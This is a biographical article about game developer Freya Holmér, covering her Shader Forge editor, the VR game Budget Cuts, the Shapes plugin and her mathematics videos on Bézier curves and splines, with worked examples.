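# Freya Holmér: game developer, tool maker and mathematics educator

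## Training, teaching and Shader Forge, 2010–2018

Freya Holmér is a Swedish game developer, tool maker and mathematics educator. Her best-known works are Shader Forge, an editor for making game graphics; the virtual-reality game Budget Cuts; Shapes, a drawing plugin; and a series of long animated videos about the mathematics of curves. Shader Forge, the first of these, grew out of a teaching job.

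A game engine, such as Unity or Unreal, is software that provides functions most games need, including drawing, physics and input, so that studios don't have to write them again for each game. To draw an object, the engine sends the graphics processor a mesh of triangles and a shader, a small program that controls how the mesh appears on screen. A shader usually has two parts. The vertex program runs once for each corner of a triangle and places that corner on the screen. The fragment program then runs for each pixel inside the triangle and sets its colour. The same mesh can look like wet stone or glass, depending on the shader. Developers sell or give away Unity plugins, which are add-ons that extend the engine, through the Unity Asset Store.

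### From level design to teaching

Holmér began by building levels for other people's games, first Serious Sam and TrackMania and later Team Fortress 2 and Half-Life 2, as she told GamesBeat's *The IndieBeat* in May 2018. She wanted to work as a level designer at Valve, which makes the last two. In 2010 she started the game design course at Futuregames, a school in Stockholm, after applying with a design document for Team Fortress 2 levels. Most of this early chronology comes from Holmér's own account in an interview with the school, *Freya Holmér on Indie and Accelerated Learning* (2018).

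Holmér's plans changed during the two-year course. She learned programming, 3D modelling and art, and interned at Avalanche Studios for part of the final year. She liked the people there, but she wanted more say in decisions and did not want to spend her career specialising in a single skill, so smaller companies seemed a better fit. After some time in the industry, she returned to Futuregames to teach Unity and programming.

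Holmér's students had just moved from Unreal to Unity, and they missed Unreal's material editor, which let artists build the look of a surface by connecting boxes on a canvas. Unity had no equivalent, so anyone who wanted an unusual surface had to write shader code. Holmér saw the students run into this while supervising their projects, and she had the same complaint herself. She was freelancing at the time, and a week of research convinced her that building an editor for Unity was feasible and would just take time, so she taught herself to write shaders and started. Students reported bugs in the early versions, and by the following year many of them were using the editor in their work.

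Unity users already had a couple of third-party shader editors, Strumpy Shader Editor and ShaderFusion. Strumpy was free and open source, but its author had stopped updating it. Holmér found the visual feedback in both editors weak and wrote a new one from scratch, partly to learn. She posted screenshots of the work in progress in the first Unity forum thread about it, *Shader Forge*, and asked what people liked and disliked in the editors they had tried.

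### How a graph becomes a shader

Shader Forge is a node-based editor in which the user builds a shader by connecting boxes, called nodes, instead of typing code. Each node performs one operation. Some supply data, such as a colour, a texture or the direction in which the surface faces, and others transform it through operations such as adding, multiplying or clamping. The last version had about 120 kinds of node. Each node shows a small picture of its output, so the user can follow a calculation and see where it goes wrong. The wires show how many numbers they carry, one for a plain value and three for a colour. The results feed into the main node, whose inputs include Diffuse (the base colour), Normal, Gloss and Emission. A preview window shows the finished shader on a sphere or another mesh.

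A small graph for matt shading needs five nodes besides the main one. The Normal Direction node gives the direction in which the surface faces at a given pixel, as an arrow of length 1; call it N = (0, 1, 0), straight up. The Light Direction node gives the direction towards the light, here L = (0.866, 0.5, 0), which is 60 degrees away from straight up. Both go into a Dot Product node, which multiplies the arrows component by component and adds the results:

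N · L = 0 × 0.866 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 = 0.5

For arrows of length 1 this number is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 where the surface faces the light squarely and 0 where the light only grazes it. A Color node supplies an orange-brown, and a Multiply node scales it by the result:

0.5 × (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.2, 0.1)

The three numbers are amounts of red, green and blue, so the pixel keeps its hue at half the brightness. On the side of a sphere facing away from the light, the dot product is negative. An amount of light can't be negative, so the Dot Product node has a setting that replaces negative values with 0. The user plugs the result into the main node's Custom Lighting input, and the preview sphere shades from orange to black. A fuller version would also multiply by the light's colour and by a factor for its fading with distance.

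Shader Forge then writes all this out as ordinary shader code. A user comparison from around Christmas 2016, *Amplify vs Shader Forge*, reproduces a complete example, and the step above is easy to find in it:

`max(0, dot( normalDirection, lightDirection ))`

A long comment above the code lists each node in the graph, with its position on the canvas and the nodes connected to its inputs. Shader Forge reads this comment to reopen the graph, and Unity ignores it. The output is a regular Unity shader, so a developer can delete Shader Forge from the project and keep using the shader.

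Strumpy's users could not easily get at the light direction, because Strumpy produced what Unity calls surface shaders. In a surface shader the author describes only the material (its colour, bumps and shininess), and Unity generates the code that applies the lights. That is convenient, but changing the lighting means writing lighting code by hand. In the 2016 comparison, the rival editor Amplify also produced a surface shader, a short program that fills in Albedo, Normal, Metallic and Smoothness and contains no lighting code. Shader Forge's version of the same material runs to hundreds of lines and computes the light's direction, colour and attenuation as named variables. Holmér had chosen to have Shader Forge write complete vertex and fragment programs, so a node could expose each of those variables. One early tester used them for a hand-drawn look, with a lookup texture for the shading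 and cross-hatching laid over it.

The choice also meant that Shader Forge had to write code that Unity would otherwise have generated, and that Holmér had to update that code whenever Unity changed its lighting.

### "Too low-level for artists"

Before Shader Forge went on sale, a forum member called imaginaryhuman criticized the idea behind it, arguing that multiplying two numbers takes a few keystrokes in a text editor, while a graph needs a box for each number, a box for the product and wires to connect them. The boxes were also labeled with programmers' terms, such as Multiply, Vector3 and Texture2D, so someone who did not understand shaders would be as lost in the graph as in the code. On this view, the tool would mostly serve people who could already do without it. The forum member added that large graphs become tangled.

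Holmér replied that many people are afraid of code and give up before they get anything out of it, and that even those who can program may want to experiment and watch each step. She wrote that shaders are low-level, and that a tool that hid the arithmetic would be a shader generator, without the freedom of an editor. She had considered friendlier names, such as "Color" for Vector3, since artists mostly use it for colours. But three numbers can also represent a direction or a displacement, and they can go outside the 0 to 1 range used for colours. With the new name, an artist who wanted to move the points of a mesh would have to move them by a "Color".

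Imaginaryhuman agreed that the editor saved people from dealing with syntax and boilerplate, but maintained the main objection, using bump mapping as an example. Bump mapping makes a smooth surface look dented by storing a direction for each pixel in a texture. To build it from nodes, the user still has to know how the texture encodes directions, how to unpack them and how to apply them to the model. Imaginaryhuman predicted that most artists would avoid the editor unless it had a further layer of ready-made tools.

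Tj Hughes, who makes the food game Nour, told GamesBeat that writing code for visual effects had seemed prohibitively complicated and that he learned to work with shaders through Shader Forge. Robert Briscoe, an artist on Dear Esther, praised it in similar terms in a testimonial that Holmér published. Complaints about a design mistake are better evidence than this praise that artists used the tool. Holmér had added a menu in which the user held down a letter key and scrolled through the matching nodes with the mouse wheel. Artists who drew with tablet pens told Holmér they could not use it because their pens had no wheel.

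Imaginaryhuman was right about what a user must understand, but underestimated how many artists would put up with learning it once each step came with a picture. A buyer in the 2016 comparison found Shader Forge much faster than typing code for the shaders it could make, but thought it removed less of the complexity than people expect, since the mathematics stays the same. An illustrator who bought an early version understood little of the tooltips but loved the program anyway. It is harder to say how many users gave up, since they had less reason to write in.

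Holmér also moved some way towards the critic. In January 2014 a buyer posted a sprawling graph for triplanar mapping, a technique that projects textures onto an object from three sides and blends them. Holmér, posting as Acegikmo in *Shader Forge* (2014), suggested on the spot a single node to replace much of it: three colours A, B and C, and a mask whose red, green and blue values are their weights, giving

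A × red + B × green + C × blue

Shader Forge gained the node a few versions later, under the name Channel Blend, and later still gained templates for common kinds of shader, such as sprites, particles and skies.

Holmér decided not to support shaders that draw an object in several custom passes. She estimated that about 98% of shaders didn't need them and that supporting them would have taken some 40% of the development time. She had also planned, since her reply to imaginaryhuman, to let users tidy tangled graphs by collapsing a group of nodes into one. At one point she intended this feature for version 1.0, but it never shipped, and users got invisible links instead.

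### Versions, launch and price

Holmér tested the editor privately in numbered alpha and beta versions before she sold it, and kept developing it in the same small steps afterwards.

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Alpha 0.07 | Several lights at once, shadows, and nodes for light direction and colour |
| Alpha 0.14 | A physically based lighting mode, in which surfaces conserve light energy |
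| Beta 0.16 | The Custom Lighting input |
| Beta 0.17 | First release on the Asset Store |
| Beta 0.28 and 0.29 | A node for typed shader code; undo and redo |
| 1.00 | Graphs run from left to right; support for Unity 5's lighting |
| 1.10 | Unity 5 becomes the minimum; its deferred rendering works |
| 1.14 | Starting presets and support for 2D sprites |
| 1.22 | Node previews run on the graphics processor, in real time |
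| 1.38 | The package includes the source code |

*Shader Forge* went on sale in January 2014. Holmér opened its Asset Store thread on 11 January, and version 0.20 followed before the end of the month. GamesBeat put the launch "over five years" before May 2018, which would mean early 2013 at the latest, but that fits the start of the work better than the start of sales. A bug in version 0.17 hid the properties that users had added to their shaders and turned some shaders bright pink, and the fix in 0.18 had to wait for Unity's approval. The editor did not yet support deferred rendering, in which the engine records surfaces first and lights them afterwards. Holmér warned in the thread that transparency and tessellation, the subdivision of a mesh into finer triangles, could break for people who used deferred rendering. The thread's questions and answers eventually ran to at least 122 pages.

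The reported price of Shader Forge varies. During testing, Holmér planned to charge $100 for the finished product, with a discount for those who bought the beta. The Asset Store offered it for $40 in a one-day deal on 7 April 2014, which Draco18s (2014) shared as a bargain on another forum in *Shader Forge on sale*. The 2016 comparison lists $95, but the usual figure is $90. GamesBeat gives that price for the years before 2018, and a hobbyist in the thread for a rival tool, *Amplify Shader Editor*, refused to pay it. Holmér suspected that she was charging too much, though she remembered only two or three complaints and said she accepted practically every refund request.

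Shader Forge sold well enough to help pay for a studio, Neat Corporation. Futuregames, the school Holmér graduated from, generously calls it the industry standard for Unity. Well-known games did use it, including Dear Esther and, according to GamesBeat, Monomi Park's Slime Rancher.

Shader Forge gained a serious competitor, Amplify Shader Editor, in September 2016. The beta cost $20 and included the full source code, although custom lighting did not work yet (Thacker, 2016). People comparing the two tools that Christmas cared roughly as much about the source code as the price. Shader Forge came as a compiled file, so a studio that depended on it could not easily repair it if its only developer lost interest. Before Shader Forge launched, a tester who had seen other plugins abandoned had raised this concern with Holmér. She replied that she used the tool herself and meant to keep it going,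 and that she could always open the source if she stopped.

### The free release

Holmér made Shader Forge free and open source on 30 April 2018. It had previously cost $90, according to GamesBeat's *Shader Forge is now open-source and free to all developers*. Anyone could now download it from the Asset Store or get the code from GitHub. The MIT licence allows people to use, change and sell the code, provided they keep the copyright notice, and the code comes without warranty.

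The first reason Holmér gave was lack of time. Budget Cuts was a month from release, and her work on Shader Forge had shrunk to administration and fixing the worst bugs. For years she had released at least one update a month, and sometimes three, to add features users requested and support new Unity features. Much of the later version history consists of fixes for problems with new Unity versions, including reflections that stopped working in 5.2 and again in 5.5, and physically based shaders that no longer compiled in 5.3. She also said she was burnt out on the project after about five years, and thought it "morally irresponsible" to keep charging for something she no longer supported.

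According to GameFromScratch's *ShaderForge For Unity now Free And Open Source*, shader changes in Unity 2018 had broken Shader Forge, so the free release mainly helped people using Unity 2017 or earlier and those who wanted to read the source code.

By then Unity was also building a replacement. Years earlier, imaginaryhuman had linked to a picture of what looked like Unity's own upcoming node editor, and Holmér had replied that it was a one-week prototype from an internal event. In 2018 Unity released an official editor, Shader Graph, in beta. Unity's *Introduction to Shader Graph* describes instant feedback, custom nodes and subgraphs. Subgraphs are groups of nodes that users can share between graphs, similar to the collapsible groups Holmér had never finished.

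At first, Shader Graph worked only with Unity's new scriptable render pipelines, a redesigned system for drawing a scene. In *Shader Forge plugin?* (2018), bgolus explained this to a user who could no longer find Holmér's tool in the store. Projects on the older system could buy Amplify or try a copy of Shader Forge that other people had patched. Amplify is still on sale, at $80, and had a new release in October 2026.

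In a note on the GitHub page, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, Holmér promised users occasional fixes to the code, mostly when she needed one herself, and asked people not to pressure her. The last change dates from January 2023. By November 2024 other developers had made 532 copies of the repository to work on.

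## Budget Cuts, Flowstorm and Shapes, 2013–2020

Holmér founded Neat Corporation, a Stockholm studio, with Jenny Nordenborg, who had studied 3D graphics at Futuregames in the same year. Neat Corporation gives 2013 as its founding year. Futuregames says the studio was founded after Shader Forge had started to sell well, but the editor only went on sale in January 2014, so the income probably paid for the studio's early work rather than its founding.

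The founders' first idea was Flowstorm, a cross between a platform game and a racing game. According to the podcast host Tim Bourguignon, in *Freya Holmér, a level-designer turned game-developer*, they were a few weeks into it when they went to the Game Developers Conference in the United States. At a Unity party there, they ended up at a table with strangers who turned out to work at Valve on the Vive, a virtual-reality (VR) headset that Valve was developing with HTC. The meeting helped Neat get a Vive before it went on sale, and the founders put Flowstorm on hold. In a 2016 interview with Will Shanklin of the technology site Gizmag, Holmér said the meeting took place at the 2015 conference and that the headset arrived late.

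### A game that needs the headset

The Vive tracks the player's head and two hand-held controllers around a room, so a player who crouches or reaches out does the same in the game. Holmér and Nordenborg spent two weeks on prototypes to find uses for this tracking. Holmér looked for actions that would be boring without a headset, and Bourguignon records her view that a good VR game should have a mechanic that works only in VR. Throwing things and playing hide-and-seek both met this standard. To hide under a desk in VR, for example, the player has to get down on the floor instead of pressing a crouch button.

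They chose a stealth game because they found it so intimidating to have an enemy point a gun at them. In *‘Budget Cuts’ & Room-Scale Physical Gameplay*, Holmér told the podcaster Kent Bye about a developer from the Job Simulator team who met her first robot, curled up on the floor and screamed until it killed her. Nordenborg's favourite players leaned down to look through an opening below them, hit their heads on the real floor, felt stupid and did it again seconds later.

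In the 2016 demo, the player is an aspiring spy who sneaks through a building full of robots to find and approve a job application. In the finished game, the player is an office worker at a conglomerate called TransCorp, where robots are replacing the staff and people the company reports to Human Resources disappear. A caller named Winta warns the player to get out and sends instructions by fax. Armed robots patrol the offices, and one shot sends the player back to the last save point. The player's weapons are mostly knives, which Winta calls letter openers.

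### Moving by portal

A player can walk only as far as the room allows. Neat designed Budget Cuts for about 2 by 2 metres of space, but wanted large levels. Most first-person games move the character with a joystick, which makes many people sick in a headset because they see an acceleration that their inner ear does not detect. Holmér wanted nobody to get motion sickness, so she ruled out all artificial acceleration.

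Neat first tried plain teleportation, in which the player points at a spot and presses a button to move there instantly. It made nobody sick, but Holmér found the sudden cut jarring, and it didn't suit the game world. Neat based its solution on two older games, as she explained in MCV's *How Portal and Unreal Tournament solved VR's movement problem*. Unreal Tournament has a translocator, a device that fires a small pad the player can then teleport to. Valve's Portal has openings that join two distant places.

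In Budget Cuts, the player fires a beacon, which flies in an arc. When it lands, a round portal opens at the player's hand and shows the surroundings of the landing point in proper depth. The player can move the portal to check for guards. If the player presses a button, the portal grows and wraps around them until the new place fills the whole view. Nothing accelerates during the transition. The game has two cameras, one at each location, and the share of the view from the camera at the landing point rises smoothly to 100%.

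Drawing a portal with real depth takes a lot of computing power, because a headset already needs a separate picture for each eye and the portal adds a second pair. Holmér later gave a conference talk, *The Portal Locomotion of 'Budget Cuts'*, on the device's design and how Neat got it to run fast enough.

The portal also changed the stealth. Players could now look around a corner without leaning, which Holmér called "sort of an issue", since leaning was part of the fun. They could also reach places they couldn't have walked to undetected, so the levels had to allow for that. In the finished game, robots can see and shoot through the portal, so peeking through it is also risky. Shanklin tried to throw an object through the portal but couldn't, and Holmér said Neat would probably leave it that way. Otherwise a player could attack a robot from safety instead of standing behind it.

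By Holmér's own test, the portal is an odd centrepiece, because the two games that inspired it were made for ordinary screens. But it lets players stay in VR long enough, and travel far enough, for throwing and hiding to fill a whole game.

### Throwing knives

The demo also had a crossbow, which failed the test. Neat gave its darts a realistic drop to make aiming harder, but it was still too easy because the player only had to point and press a button to kill a robot, whereas a knife hit felt like the player's own doing.

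Throwing is hard to reproduce, though, because the tracking system updates the hand's position only at fixed intervals. At 90 updates a second, for example, a hand moving at 9 metres a second travels 10 centimetres between updates, and the knife could leave the hand anywhere in between. The moment of release is also uncertain, because the trigger moves gradually and players differ in when they feel they have let go.

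Holmér spent a whole day testing knife throwing. She set up a scene with 88 knives and a target five metres away, threw them all, changed the code and started again, for about eight versions and roughly 700 throws. She found some improvements over the raw tracking data. However, players still gained nothing by hitting a robot from far away, because it was easier to teleport close, throw and teleport out. Neat had not solved this design problem when Shanklin asked.

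Players also had trouble with the controls. The menu for switching tools, a ring of options on the controller's touchpad, confused them, and they pressed the touchpad by accident while flailing at robots. But they understood the inventory almost at once. Holding a button brought up a bubble, and they put things in it or took them out by hand. Holmér concluded that VR games should replace menus with physical objects wherever possible, and planned a redesign. Road to VR's *‘Budget Cuts’ Review* (2018) still reports some initial trouble with changing tools and getting at the inventory.

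### Release and reviews

The demo was a breakout success among the first owners of VR headsets. At that point Neat had two people working full-time, a part-time programmer for the robots and a freelancer for music and sound, and a part-time character artist was about to join. Holmér aimed for a release by the end of 2016 but told Shanklin she wasn't sure they would make it.

Neat scheduled Budget Cuts for release on 31 May 2018, but postponed it indefinitely the day before because some people with the review version had reported performance problems. The game came out on 14 June 2018 for the Vive and the Oculus Rift, at $29.99.

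Road to VR gave the version of *Budget Cuts* from before the delay 9.2 out of 10 and called it one of the smartest VR games to date. The reviewer, who played for nine hours, complained of stuttering on the Rift and loading screens of 20 to 30 seconds after each death. UploadVR's *Budget Cuts Review* is more critical. UploadVR had refused to score the earlier version because it had so many bugs, and in the released version robots still walked into walls and weapons flew out of the player's hand during a teleport. The reviewer loved the teleporting and the improvisation it allowed, but finished the game in 3 hours and 49 minutes and thought the ending felt like a midpoint.

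OpenCritic's *Budget Cuts (VR)* gives the game an average of 77 out of 100, with 40% of critics recommending it, and Metacritic's average for the PC version is 76. Most of the OpenCritic reviews cover the PlayStation VR version, which came out on 25 September 2020 after several delays. OpenCritic's *Budget Cuts (VR) Reviews* also lists a 6.5 out of 10 from July 2018, closer to the launch, from a reviewer who pleaded for the bugs to be fixed. So critics generally liked the game, and even the harsher ones tended to blame the bugs and the length rather than the portal or the knives.

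Neat released a sequel, *Budget Cuts 2: Mission Insolvency*, in 2019. Road to VR called it "Great Action in a Slightly More Generic Sequel" in a headline, while a critic quoted on OpenCritic's *Budget Cuts 2* page preferred its new tools and more varied levels to the original's.

### Expectations and burnout

Holmér has mostly bad memories of finishing the first game. According to Bourguignon's paraphrased notes on their conversation, the demo's success created expectations that the full game could hardly meet. Neat took two more years to finish the game, and by then its mechanics were no longer new. The release was a success, but people had expected more. Bourguignon describes the last months as a "death march", and Holmér called this the only time she had burned out.

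This burnout overlapped with her burnout from Shader Forge, which she had given away six weeks before the release. She told Bourguignon that the only known remedy is to get away from the cause. After a few months of sick leave, she began to feel creative again and went back to Flowstorm.

### Flowstorm and learning in public

Holmér had started livestreaming with game jams, in which she made small games in a short time, and had gained a group of regular viewers. She then took up Flowstorm again and streamed its development on Twitch. By December 2018, according to Futuregames, she was splitting her working time equally between Neat and the streams. Many viewers were new to game development, while others had years of experience.

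Streaming kept Holmér motivated and let her teach, though she admitted to Bourguignon that she had worked out these reasons for streaming afterwards. Viewers also questioned her decisions as she made them. She compared this to reading YouTube comments in real time and advised people with low self-esteem not to stream. Comments on her art bothered her most. She could manage three or four hours at a time, but Twitch rewards people for streaming as long as possible.

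The streams suited her view that people learn fastest when they need a skill for something they already want to make. She gave a talk on how people learn at GlitchCon, a digital games festival, in October 2018, and discussed the subject again that month in Nice Games Club's *Self-education, et al* (2018), a podcast episode that she also streamed. She learns programming by setting up a project she can't finish without it, rather than by opening a book. She learned the piano the same way, by picking songs she liked and skipping the theory. She thinks the most common mistake beginners make is looking for tutorials on how to make games before they have a game they care about.

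Shader Forge is her best example, since she taught herself to write shaders to build it. But Holmér also had top grades in mathematics, programming and physics at school, and barely passed the subjects that didn't interest her. Someone with less of that background may get stuck without knowing which mathematics would solve the problem. Her method works better with somebody to ask, such as experienced developers in a Twitch chat. She also had this at Futuregames, where she valued teachers who could answer questions about working in the industry.

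### Shapes

In the same December 2018 interview, Holmér mentioned several smaller Unity plugins that she hoped to release soon. The one that became best known is Shapes, a plugin for vector graphics, which are images described by shapes and formulas instead of stored pixels. On the plugin's web page, Holmér says it had long bothered her that the HTML5 canvas, the drawing system in web browsers, was better than Unity at basic things like lines and discs.

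A game engine normally draws a disc as a polygon with many sides, built from triangles. Up close the straight sides become visible, and adding more triangles takes more work. Shapes draws the disc on a single quad, a flat rectangle made of two triangles, and leaves the outline to the shader. For each pixel in the rectangle, a shader of this kind typically computes the distance to the edge of the disc:

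d = √((x − a)² + (y − b)²) − r

Here (x, y) is the pixel, (a, b) is the centre of the disc and r is its radius. The result is negative inside the disc and positive outside. The formula describes a true circle, so the edge stays round however far the camera zooms in. The program can make the disc bigger by increasing r, without changing the mesh.

If the shader simply coloured every pixel with a negative d, the edge would look like a staircase. Anti-aliasing hides the steps by making pixels at the edge partly transparent. With d measured in pixels, a simple rule is

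opacity = 0.5 − d, kept between 0 and 1

For a disc with a radius of 100 pixels, a pixel 99 pixels from the centre has d = −1 and is solid. At 100.25 pixels the opacity is 0.25, and at 101 it is 0. Many games instead smooth the whole picture after drawing it. Holmér calls her version local because each shape smooths its own edge, so it works even in a project with no other anti-aliasing.

Simple line-drawing code often produces jagged lines one pixel wide. Shapes draws lines of any thickness, in 2D or 3D. The user can set the thickness in metres, which makes distant lines look thinner, or in pixels, which keeps the thickness constant on screen. Shapes fades out lines that are too thin for the screen to show properly, so that they don't turn into a flickering row of dots. The user can round the corners of a polyline (a chain of connected lines), extend them to a point (a miter join) or cut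 them off flat (a bevel join).

Irregular polygons are harder because no short formula describes an arbitrary outline. Shapes has to cut the polygon into triangles to build a mesh, then rebuild it when a point moves. Holmér added these polygons in August 2020 and was still fixing the triangulation in February 2022, when she wrote in the Shapes changelog that she'd had to "unclever my clever triangulation solution". Single triangles also lacked local anti-aliasing (smoothing) until April 2021.

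There are two ways to use the plugin. A designer can place a disc in the scene as an object, adjust its radius and colour in Unity's editor, and it stays there until someone removes it. A programmer can instead draw from code, in what programmers call immediate mode:

`using( Draw.Command( cam ) ) { Draw.Thickness = 0.1f; Draw.Line( a, b ); }`

This draws a line from point a to point b for the camera cam. The line lasts for one frame, so the code has to run every frame to keep it visible. That is tedious for a static logo, but convenient for a health bar or an aiming line, whose shape depends on changing values, and for drawing what a program is doing while debugging. The thickness setting applies only between the braces. In the early versions it stayed in effect afterwards and could affect shapes elsewhere in the program. Holmér changed this in March 2021, a month after she introduced `Draw.Command`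 so that the graphics processor could draw many similar shapes at once.

The plugin's shapes don't react to light, and it can't import SVG files, the standard format for vector graphics. Each shape's shader is so specialised that only people who can write shaders can customise it much. Unlike Shader Forge in its paid years, though, the plugin comes with its source code.

Holmér released Shapes to her supporters on Patreon on 13 June 2020 and was moving it to the Asset Store ten days later. In December, Unity's *Breakout assets of 2020* (2020) called it "an instant bestseller" and quoted a customer who praised its speed and especially its dotted lines. The post, which advertised a sale, gives no sales figures. Unity Asset Store's *Shapes* still lists the tool, with a new version from April 2026, a regular price of $100 and 5,635 users who have marked it as a favourite. Holmér also used Shapes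 to make her mathematical animations.

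## Teaching mathematics on video, 2018–2023

Holmér first shared her mathematical animations on Twitter, in short threads. One thread covered Bézier curves, the smooth curves used in fonts and drawing programs. Other short animations explained radians, the cross product and motion blur. By the summer of 2020 she was thinking of writing a visual online book on the mathematics that game developers need most, according to PatronHunt's *Freya Holmér*, a copy of her Patreon text. Much of her longer teaching was live. She had little time to make prerecorded videos but hoped that income from Patreon would change that.

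### Lectures for game developers

Holmér's *Math for Game Dev*, subtitled "An Improvised Live Course", runs from scaling and vectors to derivatives. Math for Game Devs, her more structured series for aspiring game developers, was on YouTube by August 2021, when a learner who had struggled with mathematics at university published notes on it in *Math for GameDev* (2021). The three-hour first lecture covers vectors and the dot product, and later ones cover coordinate spaces, trigonometry, interpolation and velocity. Holmér taught a longer version in 2022. Its Part 10 lasts 3 hours and 47 minutes and covers splines, complex numbers and quaternions, the four-part numbers that game engines use for rotations.

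Holmér set exercises to solve in Unity, such as bouncing a laser off walls or mounting a turret on uneven ground, and went through the solutions in the next lecture. She asked students not to look the answers up, because most are so short that seeing one leaves nothing to work out. The fourth lecture, *Interpolation and Velocity*, has a problem labelled "BC Inventory", presumably after Budget Cuts.

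One early exercise asks how a game can tell whether the player is looking at an object. A programmer called luizppa, who published solutions in *Math For Game Development* in 2022, gives the example of objects in Outer Wilds that change position only when the player looks away. Suppose the player stands at (0, 0) and faces in the direction (1, 0), and the object is at (4, 3). The object is 5 units away, so dividing (4, 3) by 5 gives an arrow of length 1 that points towards it, (0.8, 0.6). The dot product of the two directions is

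(1, 0) · (0.8, 0.6) = 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8

The same calculation shaded the sphere in Shader Forge, but here the player's gaze replaces the surface direction. The result is again the cosine of an angle, and the designer chooses a threshold for it. At 0.7, anything within about 45 degrees counts as seen, so this object, at 37 degrees, sets off the trigger. It would not do so at 0.9, where the limit is about 26 degrees. Without the division by 5, the result would have been 4, and distant objects would pass the test too easily.

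A later exercise uses the dot product to widen a camera's view until a group of points fits inside it. *Math for GameDev*, a learner's account, reports solving it but finding it hard to convert the points into the camera's own coordinates.

Holmér collects code for this kind of mathematics in Mathfs, a free library for Unity that she started in May 2020. She writes in *Become a sponsor to Freya Holmér* that she kept rewriting the same functions for every project, and did not enjoy looking up how to intersect two line segments "for the 8th time in my life". The library can also calculate how fast a character must throw something to hit a target at a given distance. Holmér warns in her notes to *Mathfs* that she changes the code without much thought for projects that already use it, so it is safer to install a numbered version. According to Ecosyste.ms, 2,317 GitHub users had starred the library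 by May 2024.

### The Beauty of Bézier Curves

In the summer of 2021, Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, and James Schloss invited people to publish a new explanation of a piece of mathematics. 3Blue1Brown's *The Summer of Math Exposition* (2021) asked for clear, memorable entries that gave people a reason to care within 30 seconds. Holmér made *The Beauty of Bézier Curves*, which was online by 21 August. She animated it in Unity with Shapes, Mathfs and some tools of her own that she described as partially broken.

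A Bézier curve gets its shape from a few control points. Holmér builds it from linear interpolation, which programmers shorten to lerp. The lerp from a to b is the point a fraction t of the way between them:

lerp(a, b, t) = (1 − t)a + tb

For example, a curve can have the four control points (0, 0), (0, 4), (4, 4) and (4, 0). At t = 0.5, every lerp gives a midpoint. The lerps between neighbouring control points are (0, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 2). The lerps between those are (1, 3) and (3, 3), and the lerp between these two is (2, 3), which is on the curve. Doing the same for every t from 0 to 1 traces an arch from (0, 0) to (4, 0). The two middle control points pull the arch upwards, but it never reaches them.

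Multiplying out the lerps gives each control point a weight:

(1 − t)³, 3(1 − t)²t, 3(1 − t)t², t³

At t = 0.5 the weights are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and they lead to the same point:

x = 1/8 × 0 + 3/8 × 0 + 3/8 × 4 + 1/8 × 4 = 2

y = 1/8 × 0 + 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 4 + 1/8 × 0 = 3

The weights are also the chances of getting 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads in three coin tosses. Danielle Navarro, who had used Bézier curves in computer art for years without looking into the mathematics, explains this link in *Bézier curve* (2024). Navarro also describes t as the proportion of the distance travelled along the curve, which is a natural assumption but wrong for most curves. Holmér devotes the end of the video to this problem.

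If t rises steadily, a ball following the arch has velocity (0, 12) at the start, (6, 0) at the top and (0, −12) at the end, so it moves twice as fast at the ends as at the top. The arch is exactly 8 units long. The ball covers 2.375 units in the first quarter of the time and only 1.625 in the second. To make it move at a constant speed, a program can measure the distance covered at many values of t, store the results in a table and look up the t for each distance. For a quarter of the arch's length, t is about 0.2.

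Holmér also differentiates the velocity to get acceleration and combines the two to get curvature, which measures how sharply the curve bends. At the top of the arch, the curvature is 2/3, the same as for a circle of radius 1.5.

One informed criticism concerns the bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the curve. Holmér finds it by solving for the points where the curve stops moving sideways or upwards. In the MetaFilter discussion *Hey, Bézier Curves (SLYT)* (2021), a commenter called scruss called this clever but pointed out an old trick from printer fonts. If the designer starts a new curve at each highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost point, the program can read the box straight off the control points. For example, if the arch is split at its top, (2, 3), the left half has the control points (0, 0), (0, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), none higher than the curve's top. Unlike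 Holmér's method, the trick works only for curves prepared in this way.

Gus Mueller, the developer of the image editor Acorn, wrote in a post also titled *The Beauty of Bézier Curves* that he would have learned the subject much faster if the video had existed when he was writing Acorn's curve tools.

The contest drew over 1,200 entries. According to 3Blue1Brown's *SoME1 results*, participants made about 13,000 pairwise comparisons to produce a top 100, and Sanderson then picked five winners, including Holmér's video. Each winner was due $1,000. Some participants marked down entries that weren't videos, which helped Holmér in the first round, although Sanderson and Schloss also looked through many of the other entries themselves. Sanderson told Scott Hershberger, for *The World of YouTube Math Communication* (2022), that many of the winners had found an audience on YouTube before he announced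 them.

### The Continuity of Splines

Holmér worked for about a year on the sequel, *The Continuity of Splines*, which lasts 1 hour and 14 minutes. It was out by 7 January 2023, when hypnogogue (2023) recommended it on MetaFilter in *Why are splines?*. The first of its five chapters reviews Bézier curves, and the others are about joining curves.

A long path needs many control points, and in a single Bézier curve, moving any one of them changes the whole path. A spline avoids this by joining short curves end to end, so the designer can change one part without changing the rest. This is called local control. How much local control the designer has depends on the spline's continuity, which is how smoothly the curves meet.

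A second curve, with four control points of its own, can continue the arch. It has to start at (4, 0) or there will be a gap. Matching only the position, which mathematicians call C⁰ continuity, still allows a sharp corner where the curves meet.

For C¹ continuity the velocities must match too. The arch ends with a velocity of three times the step between its last two control points:

3 × ((4, 0) − (4, 4)) = (0, −12)

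The second curve starts with three times the step between its first two control points, so its second control point must be (4, −4).

C² continuity also requires equal accelerations. At the end of the arch the acceleration is

6 × ((4, 0) − 2 × (4, 4) + (0, 4)) = (−24, −24)

and the second curve, if c is its third control point, starts with

6 × (c − 2 × (4, −4) + (4, 0))

The two are equal if c = (0, −12), which leaves the designer only the endpoint to choose. Matching the next derivative as well would fix the endpoint at (−16, −24), and the second curve would only extend the first.

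The loss of control spreads along the spline. If the designer places the next endpoints at (8, 0) and (12, 0) and keeps matching accelerations, the third control points of the successive curves are at (0, −12), (36, 44) and (−80, −164). Moving the arch's own third control point by 1 unit shifts those points by 4, 15 and 56 units. Viewers liked Holmér's remark that such a spline "yeets off".

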